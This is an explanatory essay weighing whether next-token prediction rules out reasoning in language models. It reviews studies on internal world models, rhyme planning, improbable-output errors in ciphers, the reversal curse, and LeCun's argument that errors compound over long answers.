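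Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since taken different positions. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that in a 2025 book, Bender and Alex Hanna reject any use of words such as "understanding" or "reasoning" for these systems and call them "souped-up autocomplete". Mitchell published a 2026 blog post titled *No, AI is not a "stochastic parrot"*. She distinguishes language models from AI systems and does not count the systems as parrots, according to a comment under the LessWrong essay. The distinction matters because the 2021 argument was about a language model on its own. Mitchell still finds the phrase useful as a warning against treating AI as human.

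### When an explanation by training rules out an ability

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also explains that, to avoid the Redescription Fallacy, a critic who argues from a plain description of a system needs evidence that a system fitting that description is inherently incapable of the process in question. The circuit theorems supply such evidence for a single forward pass. The description "it only predicts the next word" does not show this by itself. Someone would also have to show that a system can predict the next word well without the ability, or that a next-word predictor cannot have it.

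*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the related idea that a model's training explains its behaviour so well that we need not credit it with reasoning or beliefs. The paper argues that this works only if the explanation from training is incompatible with one that cites reasoning or beliefs, and is also the better of the two.

The first condition often fails. A neurologist can explain someone's behaviour by the firing of neurons without denying that the person was solving an equation. "It was trained to predict text" and "it can add" are compatible in the same way, because predicting text includes adding. For a text made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, training reduces the total penalty

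$$-\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "17 times 23 is 391", and that 391 is one token. A model that knows only that some three-digit number comes next spreads its probability over 900 numbers, and its penalty for that token is $\ln 900$, or about 6.8. A model that does the multiplication and gives 391 a probability of 99% has a penalty of about 0.01. Training therefore rewards arithmetic wherever the text contains sums. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about logic, with a sentence that states that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and leaves the conclusion blank. Next-token prediction on varied text is a very general description that covers a large number of particular tasks.

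The training objective is no reason to expect a model to fail, although rewarding an ability does not guarantee that the model will learn it, as the small transformers that failed at multiplication show.

The second condition is about what an explanation can predict. To test whether children can keep track of other people's false beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look. If a model correctly answers that she will look in the basket, one person might say that it has a grasp of other minds and expect it to succeed on other stories, while another might say that it matched the story to a familiar pattern and expect it to fail when the details change. Both explanations are compatible with next-token training, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the appeal to training explains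 everything in retrospect and predicts nothing. This goes a little too far. Although the training objective doesn't predict a general inability to reason, together with facts about the data it does predict some weaknesses, such as lower accuracy when the right answer is an unusual string of words.

Pattern matching is sometimes a better explanation of a model's answer than ability is. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died in a crash, because "that boy is my son", and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Memorisation explains that mistake well. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a mistake people make: when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they tend to answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. The model's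 answer is still wrong, but the comparison shows that this sort of failure can coexist with an ability to reason.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training can make a model's statements about its feelings weak evidence of whether it has any. A model trained on many human descriptions of conscious experience would produce such descriptions whether or not it was conscious. The same reasoning does not apply to arithmetic, because a system that reliably gives the right answer to new sums can do sums, however it learned to.

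According to the parrot argument, a system cannot understand at all, however it behaves, unless it has a history of conversation with other speakers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that nobody has established which history understanding requires. They add that a model might learn to represent readers' wishes during reinforcement learning, when its score comes from an estimate of what people prefer. Their first reply seems right, but it leaves open whether language models understand.

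### Board positions inside an Othello model

Performance alone could mislead even a careful tester. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table written in advance. It would pass any test of conversation, but most philosophers agree it would not be intelligent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* proposes treating "this model is only a lookup table" as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. Some of the best evidence comes from studying how the models work internally.

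Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this claim in 2022 using the board game Othello. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, without the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Another network, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games, so memorisation did not explain the result.

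The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the main network's internal activity. At best, it got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong when used on a network with random parameters, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

The activity might still have reflected the board without affecting the predictions. To check this, Li and colleagues altered the activity in the middle of a game until the probe read a different board, with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors averaged 2.68 without the alteration and 0.12 with it, so the network was using its record of the board to choose moves. The alteration worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

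This refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict the next token of a sequence cannot have a model of what the sequence is about. But Othello is a far easier case than English, because its rules are exact, its board has 64 squares, and 20 million random games cover it thoroughly.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Critics have also argued that a model that produces one word at a time cannot plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

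The researchers broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each correspond roughly to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected it to write most of the second line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". They tried such insertions on 25 poems, and in about 70% of cases the line ended with the inserted word.

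So a model that produces text one token at a time can still choose the end of a line first. Next-token training even gives it some reason to plan, because poets choose their words to reach a rhyme, and a model that has guessed the rhyme can better predict the words before it. The experiment tested only a short plan, covering one line of verse. The model had also received further training, so the experiment does not show that next-token training alone is enough to produce the ability.

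### Correct directions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that good predictions do not guarantee a good model of the world. They trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activity. By the standards of the Othello study, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

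The researchers then applied a stricter test, which checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should, because a driver has the same options after either route. The network trained on the shortest routes passed this test only about 10% of the time. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. These flaws made the network less reliable when it had to detour. Almost all of its routes were valid without interference, but only about two thirds were valid when the researchers forced it to take a different legal turn 1% of the time.

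A network trained on random journeys did much better on most of the tests and coped better with detours. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random legal games scored almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games, which cover far fewer positions, scored badly. All these networks were transformers trained by next-token prediction. Whether they ended up with a coherent model depended on the data, so the training objective alone can't establish whether a network has one.

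In 2025 Vafa and several of the same colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law of gravity implied by its answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Johannes Kepler also described orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so missing this particular explanation doesn't mean the model learned nothing general. The failure still matters to anyone relying on such a model in new circumstances.

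### Wallace on natural selection and mathematics

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, made a very similar argument about people. In 1869 and 1870 he argued that natural selection could not have produced the human mind, because it preserves only what is useful at the time and makes a creature only slightly better than its competitors. Wallace thought that prehistoric people, and the peoples whom Victorians called savages, had no use for abstract ideas of number and form. Yet their brains were almost as large as those of European philosophers, and they could learn what Europeans learned. By his reasoning, selection should have given them a brain only "a little superior to that of an ape". He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

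Darwin was dismayed and wrote to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not murdered "your own and my child". Thomas Huxley replied that Wallace had greatly underestimated how much thought it takes to track animals and live in a small society. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright answered that an ability can arise alongside useful ones without having been useful itself. A brain that can learn a language, follow tracks and predict what rivals will do may also be able to learn geometry, even if geometry never helped anyone's ancestors survive.

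Wallace was roughly right that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, but he wrongly assumed that it can therefore produce only abilities that serve them directly. The argument about next-word prediction rests on the same assumption, which is even less justified for language models. Natural selection never favored people for proving theorems, but a language model's training text contains theorems and their proofs, so the model gets a lower penalty if it can follow them.

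The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can lead to abilities that its description does not mention, but not that next-word prediction will do so with this kind of network. Evolution also worked over hundreds of millions of years, on creatures that acted in the world and suffered the consequences. Someone could accept everything Huxley and Wright said and still think that acting in the world is essential to understanding.

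### The 2026 exchange

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and described them as guessing which word is likely to come next. In a 2026 reply in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper mainly argued that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into a base version of GPT-2, and it continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for an answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. Later training makes a chatbot respond to such requests instead of just continuing the text.

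One reader objected that a chatbot is still a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities of a model that already holds almost all the information. The chatbot does still give a probability to each possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human writer would put next, because training has raised the probability of whatever scored well. Grzankowski, in the earlier article about baseball and whisking eggs, compares this change to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner before its makers redesigned it as a toy, with colours and moulds. It would be odd to insist that Play-Doh is really a cleaner. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its manufacturer has hardly changed the formula it developed to displace water. Language models are more like Play-Doh than WD-40,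 because developers do change them for their new purposes.

Piper overstates her case by attributing almost all of a model's intelligent behaviour to the later stages of training. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, as she partly acknowledges, so her comparison mixes the effects of later training and size. GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers as a base model. Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves reproduce a page of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group that GPT-3 wrote from a short prompt. A large base model has many abilities, though bringing them out may take some skill.

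In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, also 2026), Scott Alexander gives an answer meant to hold even for a base model. He argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, much as a language model does with text. On this view, people and machines both learn by prediction, but "it only predicts" does not describe how either of them thinks.

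His example of the difference is another Anthropic study, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far along a spiral curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare the count with the length of the line. Knowing the training objective would not have been enough to predict this method.

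Alexander admits that his comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the companies that design the models, and next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a single brain. Neuroscientists also still debate how much of the brain predictive coding explains. His argument survives both problems because it needs only one case in which a learning process produced thoughts that were not about its goal, and human evolution is such a case. His claim that the resulting thinking looks like "good, normal thinking" in both people and AIs is weaker, because that depends on the model and the task. Vafa's shortest-route network, for example, was often lost after one unexpected turn, and a driver who knew Manhattan would not be.

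## Weaknesses correctly predicted from the training objective

A language model's training objective can help predict where the model will make mistakes, though it does not settle whether the model can think. Models tend to do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. They also often fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it.

### Start from the problem the system had to solve

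In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed a method from biology and cognitive science, asking what problem a system developed to solve and what strengths and quirks this would give it. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them again, does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored food. People are prone to back pain partly because they walk upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

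Language models are first trained to predict the next word of Internet text, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall when the task is rare in such text, when the correct output is improbable and, less consistently, when the input is improbable. They expected this even for tasks whose single right answer doesn't depend on probability, such as reversing a list of words.

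They based the prediction about outputs on Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model should find the most probable output, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is as a piece of text. If only one output fits, the first factor is zero for all the others, so the second makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exact, so it may give a wrong output slightly more than zero for fit. It can then produce that output if it is much more common than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated these two factors, not that they actually do.

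### A shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers online. Counting back 13 places from each letter decodes "bjy" as "owl", since b becomes o, j becomes w and y becomes l. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a rot-13 message that decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 gave the last word as "own", which would have been "bja" in the cipher.

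Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of such a sentence. Then "owl" scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and "own" scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the model answers "own". If the model decoded the cipher more accurately, so that the 0.01 fell to 0.0001, "own" would score only 0.1 and the model would correctly answer "owl".

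The bias should therefore be worst when a model can barely do the task, and should shrink as the model improves. GPT-4's attempts to decode messages with a shift of 10, which it could hardly do, fit this pattern. It decoded one message, about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper, as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### What the tests found

McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from a news site as probable answers. They made improbable ones by replacing some of the words with unlikely words of the same length and then shuffling the order. For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

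| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | 67% |

Rare tasks were also harder than common ones. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common textbook examples, the shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 also applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula correctly 33% of the time, and a similar formula with no special use 0% of the time.

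The sorting test is especially convincing because it uses numbers as a control. GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. If GPT-4 simply had trouble sorting backwards, it should have done worse on descending numbers too.

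Improbable inputs usually made little difference, as predicted. Birthdays were the large exception. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have learned it from its training data. One other result did not fit the prediction well. GPT-4 did better with shift ciphers of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, even though rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers examined.

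McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. In all but two cases, accuracy was significantly lower when the correct answer was improbable. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on the shift cipher, which it could not decode at all, and Claude 3 on acronyms, where there was no clear effect. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, though it still did best with a shift of 13.

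The researchers acknowledge that they mostly used the simplest prompts and did not analyse the effects of later training. They also did not test people on the same material, and suspect that people have milder versions of the same weaknesses. They expect that any system that models text would favour probable word sequences, whether or not it learned by predicting the next word. The results therefore support reasoning from statistical training on text in general, of which next-word prediction is one case.

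### Reasoning models and old ciphers

OpenAI's o1, first available in September 2024, was a good test of whether the weaknesses would persist after a change in training, because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the earlier tasks. On rot-13, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is slightly larger than it was for GPT-4.

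In o1, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. It formed acronyms correctly from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4 had managed only 3% on the latter. But scores that close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden message was improbable, o1 was better at decoding it with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

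It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, and tended to use more for improbable answers on every task where the researchers varied probability. Part of the weakness therefore appeared as extra computation instead of mistakes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some of the weakness remains because the chain of thought is itself generated text, and because a model choosing between candidate answers may favour the one that sounds more plausible.

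There seems to be no direct replication on later reasoning models. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns related weaknesses:

- *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had six models count letters. Accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of it, and two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test used only five items and did not compare common numbers with rare ones, so it shows that counting errors have become uncommon but not what causes the rest.
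- Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight models problems in probability. Accuracy averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised the familiar wording of a problem. This resembles the effect of rare tasks, though a disguised problem may also be harder to understand.

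By autumn 2026, people were using general-purpose models to break historical ciphers, which is much harder than decoding rot-13 when the shift is given. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. It also reports that AI is helping non-specialists read historical sources, work that used to be left to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave the model a single blurry scan, and the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code.

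GPT-4's 13% was far from a limit on what language models could decipher. But these successes don't refute the prediction about improbable answers, because a general's letter is fairly ordinary text once decoded. A preference for probable text even helps a codebreaker who doesn't know the key, because the main sign of the right key is that it produces sensible language. A proper test of the prediction would encrypt ordinary letters and random lists of words with the same cipher and compare how often a model solves each.

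The same preference could mislead a codebreaker when the evidence is weak. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.1 to decipher text whose original language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. It recovered almost none of the text and consistently guessed that the language was English, as one would expect from a model that falls back on the most common possibility. A fluent solution can also be wrong. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that a model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation.

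### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

The way models learn from text gives a reason to expect trouble here. If $A$ is the name and $B$ the description that follows it, the training penalty for the sentence is

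$$-\ln p(A) - \ln p(B \mid A)$$

Training on this sentence makes the description more probable after the name. The penalty does not include $p(A \mid B)$, the probability of the name after the description, so training does not directly reward the model for learning to predict the name from the description.

This argument is not a proof, because next-word training does give some reward for learning to reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues point out that when a text states a fact in one order, the reverse order is more likely to occur too. A model that learned this regularity would predict text better. GPT-3 and the other models they tested did not learn it well enough to use it on new facts.

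The researchers trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, with each fact paraphrased 30 ways. The table gives the model's accuracy on new questions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Using larger models, more data, or extra examples that stated facts about other people in both orders did not help.

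GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers took the pairs it had identified and asked for the parent's famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. However, Llama base models, which had no such later training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

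GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how the model stores and retrieves facts from training rather than from a general inability to reason. A chatbot can therefore avoid the failure by finding the relevant web page before answering.

Changing the training also helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards. Adding more ordinary text does not solve the problem, even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

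*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared training objectives. GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Berglund and colleagues called their result surprising, so it is a less clear case of prediction than the cipher tests. But if the direction of training explains the result, training in both directions should help, and it did.

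### Harder, but not impossible

Grzankowski and colleagues complain that appeals to training can explain any result in retrospect but don't predict any. The cipher tests are a good answer to this. Someone who thought GPT-4 had learned a general method for shift ciphers would expect it to do about as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues' reasoning implied that it would do much worse with a shift of 2, and the tests confirmed this.

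McCoy and colleagues also kept their conclusion close to what the premise could support, writing that their claims had the form "X is harder than Y" and did not mean that models could not do X. Simple prompts were therefore good enough for most of their tests, as long as both tasks got the same kind of prompt. To claim that no model could decode a shift of 2, they would have had to try every way of helping it succeed. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, it decoded many more messages, but the common shifts were still easier.

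This caution makes the claim hard to refute, because McCoy and colleagues say that any setting with the predicted difference supports it, even if models do perfectly elsewhere. They regard both o1's improvement and its remaining weakness as consistent with their approach, since o1's training included reasoning and probably a great deal of next-word prediction. That is plausible, but their reasoning gives no way to estimate how large the difference will be, so nobody could have worked out the 47% in advance.

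McCoy and colleagues made one absolute prediction, that models would fail at a cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. They expected this because models have no bodies and have never used a keyboard. GPT-4 scored 0%, even with a worked example. When they gave it the replacement for every letter, it still got only 12% of the sentences right, so not knowing the layout was only part of the problem. They also accept that a model could learn the layout from text.

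## The claim that small errors must add up to failure in long outputs

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are bound to fail at long answers, however good their training. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun supposed that every token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

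$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01, the chance that every token is correct is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Training can reduce $e$ but not to zero, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun called autoregressive models "doomed" in his slides, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he said so again in September 2025.

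### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the mathematics and names three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

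Independence matters less than the other two. The probability of an answer without any mistakes is always

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

where $e_t$ is the probability of a mistake at token $t$ if everything before it is correct. This is true whether or not errors are independent, and it becomes LeCun's formula if every $e_t$ equals $e$. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. But that only matters after the first error, when the answer has already failed. Errors that come in clusters can even make flawless answers more common. If 1% of answers were wrong at every token and the rest were perfect, the average error rate would be 1%, yet 99% of answers would be correct at any length.

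The error rate is probably not constant, because some tokens are much harder to get right than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one error rate for a small number of key tokens and another for the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and errors elsewhere are negligible, the answer is correct about 82% of the time. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, the success rate still falls exponentially, but far more slowly.

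Recovery makes a bigger difference. A model can make a mistake in its chain of thought, notice it and still give the right answer. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which is mostly about the limits of transformers, includes a version of the argument that allows for this. Suppose a correct state becomes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability $c$. If $s_n$ is the probability of being correct after $n$ steps, then

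$$s_{n+1} = (1-e)\,s_n + c\,(1-s_n)$$

If a model makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and recovers from an earlier error with probability $c$, its chance of being correct settles at $c/(c+e)$ over many steps. With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, that chance is about 91%, and it does not fall further as the task gets longer. LeCun's conclusion that success falls to zero holds only if $c$ is exactly zero.

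### Correcting errors by voting

A system can also correct errors from outside the model. Suppose it makes three independent attempts at each step and keeps the majority answer. In the worst case, wrong attempts always agree with one another, so the vote fails whenever two or three of them are wrong. The probability of this is

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 74%, or to 99% with five attempts at each step.

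Attempts by the same model are often not independent. If the wording of a step misleads the model, most of its attempts will contain the same mistake, and adding votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win. If each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being like this, even unlimited voting would get all of 1,000 steps right only about 37% of the time. Rewording the prompt or using a different model may help, and so may a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as running a program to see whether it works.

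### When training does not produce an accurate predictor

LeCun's argument assumes that the model usually predicts the next token correctly. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a task where that assumption fails. Several paths run outwards from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between points, along with the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm), and has to list the points on the path from start to goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one link leads from each point towards the centre.

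In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it. This procedure, called teacher-forcing, creates a shortcut on this task. Once the model is given the first point on the correct arm, it can find each later point by looking up the link from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every point except the first, which is the only one that requires looking ahead. Since the model can predict the rest of the path without working backwards, training does little to teach it to work backwards.

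The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 of these puzzles. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles with $d$ arms, they chose the right arm about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first point, the networks nearly always followed the arm it was on to its end, whether or not that arm led to the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two short arms.

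With five arms, the model has an 80% chance of choosing wrongly at the first point and makes almost no mistakes after that, so errors do not accumulate here. Voting would not help, because the right answer is no more common than any of the wrong ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no procedure added afterwards could recover a plan from such a model. That is slightly too strong for this puzzle, because a program could keep asking the model for paths until one reached the goal, which would take about five attempts on average. But a task with many such choices in a row would take an enormous number of attempts.

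Networks trained to write the path backwards learned the task well. Some also learned it on easier graphs when the researchers hid the earlier correct tokens during training, which removed the shortcut. Teacher-forcing can therefore prevent a model from learning to look ahead, but it does not always do so, since Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

### Adding up a long list

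In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models could follow a plan without making a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The model did not have to plan or remember facts from its training.

When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning beforehand, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns, so assuming a constant rate underestimates how quickly the model failed.

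To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a set proportion of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so part of the decline came from the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to produce likely continuations of text tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length but were still misled by earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not misled, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

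The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. LeCun's formula gives 80% over that many steps only if the error rate is about one in 10,000 per step, and lower still per token.

Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to draw a more optimistic conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate $s$ is

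$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

Taking a majority vote over many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have, raised accuracy only slightly, much less than reasoning did. This would be expected if the model often could not do the step at all in a single forward pass, because voting only helps when the right answer is already the most common one.

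### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, used puzzles of adjustable size to compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. The paper found that ordinary models matched or outperformed reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The paper took this as evidence that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones.

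The compounding formula makes the sudden collapse less surprising, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows the chance of making no mistakes at two constant error rates.

| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

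A model that understood the puzzle perfectly but occasionally slipped would therefore seem to reach its limit at around eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models an explicit method and asking them for a set number of moves. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were accumulating, which the paper interprets as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

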